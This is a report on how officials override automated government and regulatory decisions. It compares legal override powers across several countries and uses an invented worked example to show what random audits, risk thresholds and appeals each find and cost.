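# Human Override of Automated Regulatory Decisions: Random Audits, Severity Thresholds and Escalation by Firms

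## What an override is and how a case reaches the official who holds it

In public administration, an override occurs when a person with the authority to do so replaces a decision produced by software with a different one. Licensing bodies, tax offices and benefit agencies use software to grant or refuse applications, set payments and choose whom to inspect. Regulators also supervise companies that use their own software to make decisions about customers and workers. Here, an automated decision means one with legal or practical effect that software produces without a person first judging the individual case.

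The power to override belongs to a senior official, either the office-holder or the delegate to whom the law gives it. That official never sees most decisions. Agencies automate largely because they have more cases than their staff can read, so someone has to decide which few a person will review.

### A refused licence

In this invented case, Marlow Spice, a company of nine people, applies to a national food agency for a licence to import dried spices. The agency's software compares the application with the agency's records, finds unpaid inspection fees recorded against a company with nearly the same name, and issues a refusal that night. Nobody at the agency has read the file. The notice gives unpaid fees as the reason and allows 28 days to ask for reconsideration.

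Marlow owes nothing. Its owner rings the help desk, where an employee notices that the two companies have different registration numbers but cannot change the outcome. He suggests that she write in, and she does. A clerk checks the date on her letter and forwards the file to the director of licensing, who holds the override power. The director compares the registration numbers, replaces the refusal with a licence and writes two sentences in the file explaining why. By then a container of cumin has spent five weeks in a warehouse at the port. The director also asks the technical staff for every other refusal that rests on a name match. They find eleven, of which four are wrong, and none of those four companies had written in.

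Importers of most foods into Canada need a licence from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA). According to CFIA's *Importing food with a valid Safe Food for Canadians licence*, software rejects an import declaration that lacks a valid licence number and returns a message with the reason. CFIA suspends, cancels or refuses to renew licences on grounds that include unpaid fees and false information.

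### Power and trigger

Marlow got its licence because the director had the legal power to replace the refusal and the owner's letter brought the case to her. The law determined who could replace the refusal and on what grounds. The letter was the trigger, which is the rule or event that sends a decision to a human reviewer.

The power to override a decision is of no use unless the case reaches someone who holds it. The same director had the same power over the four other companies' cases, but their wrong refusals stood until she went looking. The help-desk employee had the case in front of him and had spotted the mistake, but could only describe it. Statutes do not always provide both the power and a way for cases to reach the official. Australia's Imported Food Control Act, in the compilation on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), lets an authorised officer replace a computer's decision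 if another is "more appropriate in the circumstances", but the provision does not specify how the officer is to learn that the decision exists.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes two opposite failures of oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy caseloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group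 had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power over it or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The override power is a kind of causal power. A trigger supplies only part of the epistemic access, because it brings a case to the official without necessarily revealing what is wrong with it. If the director had received Marlow's refusal without the other company's registration number, she might well have confirmed it. The example of the Polish managers who frowned on overrides shows that officials may not act even when they have the power and a trigger brings them the case.

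The director's last step, the search for similar refusals, was systemic oversight rather than an override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person changes a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system. An override corrects one decision, but the fault that caused it keeps producing others until somebody changes the software. If a trigger sends the official only isolated files, the official may never see that they share a cause.

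### Whose software it is

Marlow's refusal came from the regulator's own software. Administrative law mostly addresses this setting, which includes decisions about firms as well as people. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, for instance, count both individuals and businesses as clients, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Those rules are broader than the definition used here, because they also apply when software only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

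In the other setting, the software belongs to a firm that the regulator supervises, such as a bank whose program refuses loans. The financial regulator usually cannot grant a refused loan itself, but it can order the bank to decide again, compensate customers or stop using the program. Only someone inside the bank can overturn an individual refusal, unless a statute provides otherwise.

Firm-initiated escalation, which is review that the regulated firm starts, therefore covers two different acts. When the regulator's software has made the decision, the firm appeals, and it will do so only if the decision hurt it. Marlow had every reason to contest a wrongly adverse decision, which is an error that harms the party decided about. A company that the same software had licensed by mistake would have kept quiet, because a wrongly favourable decision benefits the party that receives it.

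When the firm's own software has made the decision, escalation means a self-report, in which the firm tells the regulator that its system has a fault. The firm often has an interest in staying silent, because its customers may have borne the loss, the regulator may not know about the fault, and the report may lead to a penalty. Compliance agreements under Australian food law create a similar situation. An importer follows agreed procedures, keeps records and submits to monitoring, and an officer may accept a certificate that the procedures were followed. Under the Imported Food Control Act, failing to follow them is an offence, punishable by up to ten years' imprisonment if the failure caused a significant risk to public health. The section on these agreements does not require importers to report faults in their software, and an importer that did so voluntarily could be giving the regulator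 evidence against itself.

A large number of appeals is therefore evidence of something different from a large number of self-reports, even though an agency might file both under "raised by industry".

### What can bring a case to review

Besides relying on firms to escalate cases, an agency can select them for review by chance or by a rule about seriousness. Random audit sampling is the review of decisions drawn by chance, each with a known probability of selection. If the food agency had drawn one licence decision in fifty, it would most likely have missed Marlow's refusal. But the draw would have covered licences granted as well as refused, so it could have found a wrongly licensed company that nobody else had a motive to report. Because the probability of selection is known, the agency can also estimate from the sample how often the software errs overall. The Queensland agriculture department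 asked for "regular and frequent spot audits" in its comments on the bill that brought computer decisions into Australian food law (Petrie 2020, *Bills Digest No. 77, 2019–20*). Spot audits allow such an estimate only if the files are picked at random, because an inspector's selection would reflect the inspector's hunches.

The EDPS points out that reviewers who sample decisions see them only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no correction. It proposes sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This is sensible, but the agency then has to record each decision's probability of selection and weight the results accordingly, or its estimate of the overall error rate will be wrong.

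A severity threshold is a rule that sends a decision to review when its stakes, its risk score or the resulting harm exceeds a set level. These three measures of severity become known at different times, and a decision can be high on one measure and low on another.

The stakes of a decision are the harm it could do if it is wrong, and an agency can judge them before the software has produced anything. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* places each automation project at one of four levels according to how it affects rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. Human involvement increases with the level, according to a 2024 copy of the tool from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The level applies to the whole project, so a refusal that delays one importer by an afternoon is treated the same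 as a refusal that bankrupts another. An agency can also set a threshold by kind of decision. The Australian government said that it did not intend to let computers order the destruction of high-value goods, though Petrie noted that nothing in the bill's text would prevent it.

A score becomes available only when the software runs. Some scores measure risk, such as the chance that an importer will bring in unsafe food, and others measure confidence, the software's own estimate that its output is correct. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) lets a case run automatically only if, among other conditions, C ≥ τ_C and R ≤ τ_R, where C is confidence, R is risk and each τ is a limit set in advance. A case whose risk is above the limit therefore cannot run automatically, however high the confidence.

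A more awkward weakness of relying on confidence is that the software can be confident and wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the correct one. If the set holds one answer, the software proceeds; if it holds several, a person chooses among them. A licence application for which both "grant" and "refuse" remain in the set therefore goes to an official. But up to one set in twenty may leave out the correct answer, and if such a set holds only one answer, the wrong decision goes out with no human check. Marlow's refusal would have been of this kind, since the software had found a debt and had no information that cast doubt on it. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still not pass the case to anyone, unless its designers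 built in a mechanism for doing so.

Harm that has already occurred is the easiest of the three to recognise, but it is the last to appear. The food agency might send the director every refusal after which an importer documents a loss above a certain sum. That rule would have reached Marlow once the cumin had been at the port long enough. It works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the decision and reports it, and it cannot prevent the harm that triggers it. It can still protect the next applicant if the agency then repairs the software.

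Most agencies already have another route, which is a complaint by an affected person, such as a benefit claimant who contests a stopped payment or a bank customer who writes to the regulator about a refused loan. This report compares the other triggers with complaints. Individuals, like firms, seldom challenge mistakes in their favour, but they may have less money and advice than a firm and be less aware that software was involved.

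### Accountability and workload

We can judge a trigger for human review by how far it keeps someone accountable for the result and how much work it creates. Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a decision, and must correct it or bear consequences if it is wrong. We can measure it by checking whether the file names a decision-maker and records reasons an outsider could test, and by counting how many wrong decisions are corrected.

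Finding the name of a responsible official is easy, but that person may never have heard of the case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes an Assistant Deputy Minister, or another person whom the head of the department names, responsible for meeting its requirements, which include giving affected individuals a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. In Australia, the Imported Food Control Act treats the Secretary of the department as the maker of every computer decision under the Act, even though it allows such a decision "without any state of mind being formed".

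The named person may not feel answerable. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice in a scenario that ended in a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. Naming more people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would dissolve between two designated overseers. The EDPS has the opposite worry, that an operator will take the blame for alerts and procedures that other people designed badly.

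The share of errors that get corrected is the hardest part to measure, because nobody knows how many errors there were. Agencies tend to publish the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The firms that appeal are those with grounds to, so if the director reverses 40 of 100 appealed decisions, the software is not necessarily wrong 40% of the time.

Workload is measured in more familiar units, namely files per reviewer, delay and cost per correction. CFIA aims to process licence applications within 70 business days, takes them in order of arrival and warns that complex files may go to an inspector and take longer. For an importer with perishable stock, a delay that long can matter as much as the outcome. Cost per correction is the total cost of review divided by the number of wrong decisions corrected. If reviewers read 400 files at $60 each and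 correct 12 decisions, each correction costs $2,000. This figure is useful for comparing triggers, as a later calculation does, but it leaves out the value of files that confirm a correct decision. In a random sample, those files are also needed to measure the error rate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a framework for fraud departments, includes both the review capacity that auditing an otherwise automated case takes up at once and the evidence the audit yields, which arrives only when the true outcome is known.

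The two measures are linked. Under the Imported Food Control Act, an importer may ask the Secretary to reconsider a finding that its food fails the standards. If the Secretary does not decide within 28 days, the finding legally counts as confirmed by the Secretary. If the backlog is large enough, a wrong decision can therefore stand without anyone having read it.

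## What the law lets an official overturn

The licensing director in Marlow's case could replace the refusal simply because she judged it wrong. Many officials have narrower powers. Some statutes allow a change only in the applicant's favour, or only after a malfunction. Some of the best-known rules give the affected person a right to ask for human intervention but don't state what the official may do. These laws differ on who may override a decision, in which direction, on what ground, within what time, and what sends the case to that person.

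### Australia: changes in the applicant's favour

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026, June compilation) lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, exercise powers and meet obligations under migration law, and treats what the programs do as the Minister's own acts. Levingston (2014), in *DIBP administrative decisions by computer*, traced the country's e-visa system to this section. The section solves a legal problem. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of the Full Federal Court found that a computer-generated letter appearing to waive interest recorded no decision, because no official had made up his mind. Without section 495A, a visa granted by a program could face the same objection.

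Section 495B lets the Minister replace the computer's decision with a new one if the new decision is more favourable to the applicant, the same legal provision would have allowed it, and a certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly. The Minister has no duty to consider using the power, even when someone asks. The section sets no deadline and does not require anyone to bring a case forward.

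Marlow's owner would probably have failed under a rule like this. The food agency's software compared names, as it was designed to do, so nobody could easily have certified a malfunction. The Imported Food Control Act's test, whether another decision is "more appropriate in the circumstances", is much wider. It requires no fault in the program, and it allows a decision to be made either stricter or more lenient.

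Officials can use section 495B only to make a computer's decision more favourable, which protects applicants from having a computer-granted visa replaced with something worse. But the department therefore cannot use the section to undo a wrongly granted visa, and has to use its cancellation powers, which have their own grounds and procedures. In student visas, grants are the only decisions that computers make. A spokesperson quoted in The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system* said that computers had helped to assess applications for more than 20 years, including in decisions to grant, and that a human officer makes every refusal. Officials therefore have little use for section 495B in student visas, though they might still use it to remove a condition or lengthen a stay.

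Automation does hurt people elsewhere in the visa system. *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against federal agencies, describes a man it calls Mr D, who had won his appeal over a protection visa. A second division of the tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the first had already sent his case back to the department. Staff recorded that finding but not the reason for it, and in October 2023 the department's software ended his bridging visa. His employer suspended him. He got a new visa only on his third application, and his family went without income for more than two months.

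Section 495B would have been hard to apply to Mr D's case. The program had apparently run as designed on an incomplete record, so the malfunction ground was doubtful. The department, in its response, also describes his visa as "ceasing", whereas the Ombudsman describes an unlawful decision. If a visa lapses under the regulations without a decision, the Minister may have nothing to replace.

How a case reaches a Minister can itself be a legal question. Section 351 of the same Act, in an older copy on AustLII, let the Minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one in the public interest. The Minister had to exercise this power personally and put a statement before Parliament each time. Departmental staff screened the requests under ministerial instructions. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the High Court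 of Australia held that this screening went too far because staff were judging the public interest themselves. Hearsay, a legal journal, concludes that departments should check whether an official may delegate a power before others exercise it. Neither the decisions nor the screening in *Davis* was automated, but the reasoning matters for any method of selecting cases for an official who must decide personally. A rule that filters out weak cases may involve a good deal of judgement about their merit, whether a clerk or a program applies it, while a random draw involves none.

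The Act's time rules are stricter for applicants than for the Minister. A person counts as having received a notice at the end of the day the department posts it to their online account, so the period for seeking review can start before they have logged in.

### Britain: an officer responsible for the computer

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make decisions that fall to the Secretary of State under certain listed benefit laws. These include the laws on jobseeker's allowance, universal credit, state pension credit and child support. Where a contractor may make the decision, the contractor can be the one responsible for the computer.

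The officer is responsible for the computer's operation, and could fulfil that responsibility by keeping the system running and its rules up to date, without ever seeing a claim. Section 2 contains no power to override a decision, so it sets no ground, deadline or trigger for doing so.

Section 9 of the same Act allows the Secretary of State to revise a decision, either on a claimant's application or on the department's own initiative. Under the regulations, a claimant ordinarily has one month to apply on any ground. After that, revision requires a listed reason, such as an official error, which the department can correct at any time. The same rules apply whether a person or a computer made the original decision, because either decision is legally the Secretary of State's.

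This older and plainer design has an advantage for audits, because the department can correct an underpayment by the computer that turns up in a random sample without waiting for a letter. It can also correct an overpayment. That helps accuracy, but it gives a claimant who suspects a small underpayment some reason to keep quiet, since a revision could reduce the payment.

### Canada: human involvement by impact level

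Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department scores each project before the software makes any decisions. The department uses the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, and the score determines how much people must be involved in the decisions.

To score a system, the department answers weighted questions on topics including its design, its algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and its data, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The points for risk add up to a raw impact score. Other questions cover mitigation, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is level 1, up to 50% level 2, up to 75% level 3, and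 anything higher level 4.

Appendix C of the directive sets duties for each level. At levels 1 and 2, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels 3 and 4, the department must build in specific points where people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. Projects at level 2 and above also need peer review by outside experts, who examine the system as a whole rather than individual cases.

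The boundary between levels 2 and 3 therefore matters most for overrides, and the mitigation discount can move a project from level 3 to level 2. Suppose a licensing system scores 110 out of a possible 200 points for risk. That is 55%, or level 3, so a person must make every final decision. If the department scores well on mitigation, the score falls to 93.5, or about 47%, which puts the system at level 2 and lets it refuse licences by itself. Good safeguards are a fair reason to relax other requirements, but consultation and data checks do not help an applicant whom the software has confused with somebody else.

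Ignorance can lower the score too. Under an older copy of the Government of Canada's instructions for the tool, departments select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This lets them complete the form, but a department that has not studied its system's effects may get a lower score than one that has. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that departments previously had to complete and release the assessment, and now have to complete, approve and publish it. The added approval is a partial check because someone has to take responsibility for the score.

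At levels 3 and 4, an officer makes the decision after seeing the software's output, so there is, strictly speaking, no automated decision to override. At levels 1 and 2, the directive requires departments to tell clients how they can challenge a decision. A review then begins when a client brings a challenge, and the law governing the programme determines who hears it, on what grounds and by when.

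### Rights of the person decided about

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. An organisation ordinarily has one month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two more.

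In the EU, the Article 22 right belongs to individuals, so Marlow Spice, as a company, could not use it to have a human review its refused licence, although a sole trader in the same business might. Because the person affected must make the request, the right also does not help uncover wrongly favourable decisions.

The word "solely" matters because an organisation can place an employee between the software and the decision. If the employee approves whatever appears on the screen, little has changed for the person affected. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been uncritical, but the recommendations may also have been good. The EDPS proposes that a decision be presumed automated when operators rely heavily on a system's advice. The EU's Court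 of Justice had already moved in this direction in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Some decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted. Because the Act removes much of the restriction on automating but keeps the right to human intervention afterwards, the quality of the later review matters more than it did. The articles do not specify how senior the reviewer must be.

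California defines the reviewer more precisely. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A business must let people opt out of the automated process unless it offers an appeal to a human who knows how to interpret the software's output and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules are also due in January 2027, and its original 2024 statute included a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible.

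California's rules apply to businesses, so they concern the setting where a supervised firm owns the software. An employee of the lender overturns a loan refusal, and the regulator checks that such an employee exists and can act. Firms' duties to report incidents to a regulator are discussed later, with the records of firm-initiated escalation.

### The EU AI Act: an ability to reverse

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but gives no rights to the person affected. The maker must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), decide not to use the system in a particular case, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation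 using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to providing the causal power that Sterz and colleagues treat as a condition of effective oversight. It lets an overseer reverse an output in either direction without special grounds, but it does not specify which outputs the overseer should look at. A benefits office could therefore meet the design requirement by providing a well-placed override button, even if the staff member overseeing the system saw only one case in ten thousand.

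The high-risk list covers credit scoring, recruitment, migration and access to public benefits, among other uses. Ordinary business licensing is not on it, so Marlow's refusal would most likely fall outside Article 14 as well as Article 22.

Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

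| Text | Who may override | Direction | Ground | Time | What sends the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Migration Act, s 495B | The Minister | More favourable to the applicant only | Certified program fault | No limit stated | Nothing stated; no duty to consider a request |
| UK, Social Security Act 1998, ss 2 and 9 | The Secretary of State, through officers | Either | Any ground at first; listed grounds later | Usually one month; no limit for official error | Claimant's application or the department's own initiative |
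| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Levels 3 and 4: the person making the final decision. Levels 1 and 2: whoever hears the challenge | Either, before the decision; afterwards it depends on the programme | None stated | Levels 3 and 4: before the decision. Levels 1 and 2: set by the programme's own law | The project's impact level, or the client's challenge |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation | In practice, favourable to the person who contests | None required | One month to respond, extendable | The affected person's request |
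| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The assigned overseer | Either | None stated | No deadline stated | Nothing stated |

The provisions are weakest in the last column of the table. Section 9 of the British Act expressly allows the agency to act on errors it finds itself, but does not require it to look for them. None of these provisions requires random audits of individual decisions. Canada's directive uses a severity threshold, but only for whole projects.

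### Guidance on which decisions need a person

Guidance from regulators fills some of this gap, but it isn't legally binding. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, issued in May 2026 for self-assessment by EU institutions, is the most specific. Under the checklist, operators' task descriptions should include the power to override, their workload per shift should be capped, and they should be able to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. The power to halt the system is broader than an override and would have suited the Marlow case, where one bad rule was producing refusals for several companies.

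The checklist also makes disagreement a trigger for escalation, which the statutes do not. More than one person should independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact. If the reviewers disagree with each other, or one of them disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, a written procedure should settle the matter and, where necessary, send it to senior management. Senior officials may then see cases that no applicant has complained about. However, this trigger can work only on cases that people are already reviewing, and two reviewers who both trust the system will have nothing to escalate. The EDPS had earlier distinguished two kinds of double check. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, which allows reflection but may influence the result. In a parallel check, neither sees the other's answer, so agreement between them is better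 evidence that the decision is right.

The checklist suggests sampling at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. It also recommends logging every override and reporting measures such as override frequency to management. These figures will need careful interpretation, because staff who know that managers are counting overrides may override more or less often than the cases warrant.

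*Responsible AI in Action* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, advises regulators that human review matters most at what it calls points of consequence: licensing decisions, enforcement action, compliance assessments, and any decision that someone may review, appeal or challenge. AI suits lower-risk work such as checking applications for completeness, validating data against known rules and sorting applications by risk. On this advice, Marlow's licence should never have been refused automatically. The software could have flagged the unpaid fees, and an authorised officer would have compared the registration numbers before deciding.

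The ministry's guidance is easy to apply to refusals but harder to apply to sorting. If software ranks applications by risk and officers examine only the top of the list, the ranking in practice determines which applications go through with little scrutiny. Errors among those applications mostly favour the applicant, so nobody appeals. A regulator could follow the guidance, have a person review every refusal, and still miss most of its mistaken approvals.

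In its closing checklist, the ministry asks leaders to confirm that they have defined the points for review, intervention, appeal and override, and that a regulated party can appeal to a human. "Regulated party" includes companies, so the checklist is more useful to a firm like Marlow than data protection law is. The ministry also warns that reviewers come to accept familiar outputs, and advises regulators to review the reviewers as well as the software.

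### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment used in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorts them into three approaches: restricting decisions made by software alone, requiring that officials keep their discretion to depart from the software's advice, and requiring that the human contribution be meaningful.

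Green's first criticism is that people cannot do the job these policies assign to them. Most of the research he reviews suggests that they cannot reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, and so give way to bad advice or depart from good advice. The policies seldom refer to this research, and those that do tend to express doubts about human oversight and prescribe it anyway. (The experiments themselves come in a later section.)

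Green's second criticism follows from the first. If the law permits a questionable algorithm on condition that a human oversees it, but the human cannot oversee it, the condition makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safer, which Green calls a false sense of security. The vendor can sell the algorithm, the agency can adopt it, and when it fails, both can blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

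He would keep human oversight and still allow government algorithms, but an agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with human oversight. The agency would then have to publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed public review.

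Green's case against human oversight is strong when an official must approve each output as it appears, but weaker when the override comes afterwards. He defines "human oversight" as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Marlow's director, by contrast, had a letter from someone with a motive to find the mistake, and she could check its claim against a registration number. She might still have deferred to the software, but she did not have to find an unknown error among many correct decisions.

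Green's alternative also needs an override, because a system that has passed every review will still make mistakes, and somebody has to be able to correct them one at a time. His rule that oversight needs evidence applies to his own proposal too. Public review of a technical justification could become a formality, just as approving the software's output can, and a legislature would want evidence that the review works.

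Designing for human overseers' failings is better than defending overseers as they are. The EDPS reports a proposal by Laux (2023) based on "institutionalised distrust", the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for error and self-interest. Like Green, Laux would require organisations to justify their systems in writing. He would also limit or rotate overseers' terms, have several people share decisions, keep each body's mandate narrow, let affected people go to court, and publish the results of tests of the oversight itself. Green and Laux differ less about the problem than about when to address it. Green would put most of the effort in at the point of adoption, while Laux would extend it through the system's working life. The EDPS checklist draws on both positions, listing ways to support overseers and advising against putting into production any system that needs frequent human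 intervention to work properly.

### Whether anyone uses the power

Even where a statute allows officials to override a decision, it takes other evidence to show how often they do so, whether they were right to, and how many cases should have reached them but did not. The same questions apply to the override power in Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, which the case reports discuss further.

Practice can differ from the law for years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that between April 2022 and July 2024 software cancelled job seekers' payments without the oversight that the law required. Parliament had changed the law, but the agencies had not updated their computer systems to match. The same amendments required the employment department's Secretary to establish a framework of digital protections, which still did not exist more than three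 years later. In 2023, a comparison based only on statutes would have placed these payments among the better-protected decisions.

An override log like the one the EDPS recommends would help, but the number of overrides alone would be hard to interpret. A department that recorded no overrides in a year might have very accurate software, or it might be that nobody had sent the official a case. To find out which, the department would have to review some decisions that no one had contested.

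## What each trigger finds and costs: a worked calculation

Reviewing uncontested decisions takes staff time away from appeals, so an agency has to decide how to divide that time. The example below compares the choices. All of its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose the food agency that refused Marlow's licence makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 2,000 of them (2%) are wrong, half wrongly adverse and half wrongly favourable. Its staff can review 1,000 decisions a year, at $60 each. To begin with, suppose also that they catch every error in the decisions they review and never overturn a correct one.

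### The same 1,000 reviews under each trigger

If the agency draws all 1,000 files at random, it can expect to find about 20 errors, ten of each kind, at $3,000 per correction, and to leave the other 1,980 uncorrected. The sample also gives the agency an estimate of the error rate across all 100,000 decisions. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n files is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, that is 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.1% and 2.9%.

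Suppose instead that the software gives each decision a risk score, and that 6% of the 1,000 highest-scoring decisions are wrong. Reviewing those 1,000 finds 60 errors, three times as many as a random sample of that size would on average, at a cost of $1,000 per error. But the remaining 99,000 decisions still contain 1,940 errors, and because the agency hasn't reviewed any of them, it cannot tell whether the score caught most of the errors or, as here, only 3%.

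Suppose that 1,000 firms appeal and 30% of them are right. The agency corrects 300 decisions at $200 each, not counting what the firms spent on their appeals. Appeals find errors efficiently because each firm knows its own case and has already done part of the search. But all 300 corrections are of wrongly adverse decisions. Another 700 wrongly adverse decisions stand because nobody contested them, and all 1,000 wrongly favourable decisions stand too. An official who mistook the 30% reversal rate for the software's error rate would overstate the error rate fifteenfold.

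The director's workload also differs by trigger. If staff read the files and pass on only the errors, she decides 20 overrides a year with random sampling, 60 with the threshold and 300 with appeals. This example leaves out self-reports by firms because they depend largely on penalties, which a later section covers.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers miss some errors, and the next section examines how often. If the agency's staff catch 70% of errors, appeals still yield far more corrections (210) than the threshold group (42) or the random sample (14).

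The estimate is distorted more than the ranking. The random sample now shows an error rate of 1.4%, give or take 0.7 points. The margin is narrower than before even though the estimate is worse, because the formula accounts only for chance in which files are sampled. A bigger sample would be worse in one respect, because with 3,000 files the agency would report 1.4%, give or take 0.4 points, and that range excludes the true rate.

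Dividing 1.4% by 0.7 gives the right answer only if the agency knows that its staff catch 70% of errors. To find out, it could have a second person reread some of the files, or plant files with known errors. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes a similar statistical correction when it estimates unpaid tax from audits. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the correction raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not analysed why its examiners missed so much, so nearly half of the estimate came from an adjustment that it could not fully explain.

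Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, the random sample produces about ten false reversals alongside the 14 real ones. The agency would then record an error rate of 2.4%, which is close to the true rate only because the false reversals and the errors reviewers missed partly cancel out. About four in ten of its overrides would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Among the appeals, the same reviewers would make about seven false reversals and 210 real ones, because far more of those files contain an error.

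### Dividing the capacity

The agency could use all three triggers. If it reviewed 200 files drawn at random, 300 from the threshold group and 500 appeals, it would find 4 + 18 + 150 = 172 errors. This assumes that the files reviewed in each group have the same error rate as the whole group; if staff took the highest scores first, the 300 threshold files would probably yield more than 18 errors. The agency would correct 128 fewer errors than if it reviewed only appeals, but it would find a few wrongly favourable decisions that no firm would have appealed.

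The overall estimate is imprecise, however. With 200 random files, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the error rate itself. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the formula works badly when a sample contains only about four errors. An exact calculation gives a range from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

| Use of 1,000 reviews | Errors found if staff catch all | Errors found if staff catch 70% | Cost per correction (all caught; 70% caught) | Wrongly favourable errors found if staff catch all | Margin on the overall error rate |
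|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 14 | $3,000; $4,290 | 10 | ±0.9 points |
| Threshold group | 60 | 42 | $1,000; $1,430 | 30, if half are of each kind | No estimate |
| Appeals | 300 | 210 | $200; $290 | 0 | No estimate |
| Split: 200, 300 and 500 | 172 | 120 | $350; $500 | 11 | ±1.9 points |

A director who wants to know whether the software's error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5% needs a margin of error of at most half a percentage point. Solving the formula for sample size gives n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 files, which is three times the agency's capacity. Halving the margin would take four times as many files, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

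Official precision standards can be much looser. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, quote a 2018 US budget office rule that asked agencies to estimate their improper payment rate to within three percentage points. The office later gave agencies more discretion. An agency with a 2% error rate could meet the 2018 rule by checking about 84 files, but it would learn only that its error rate was below 5%.

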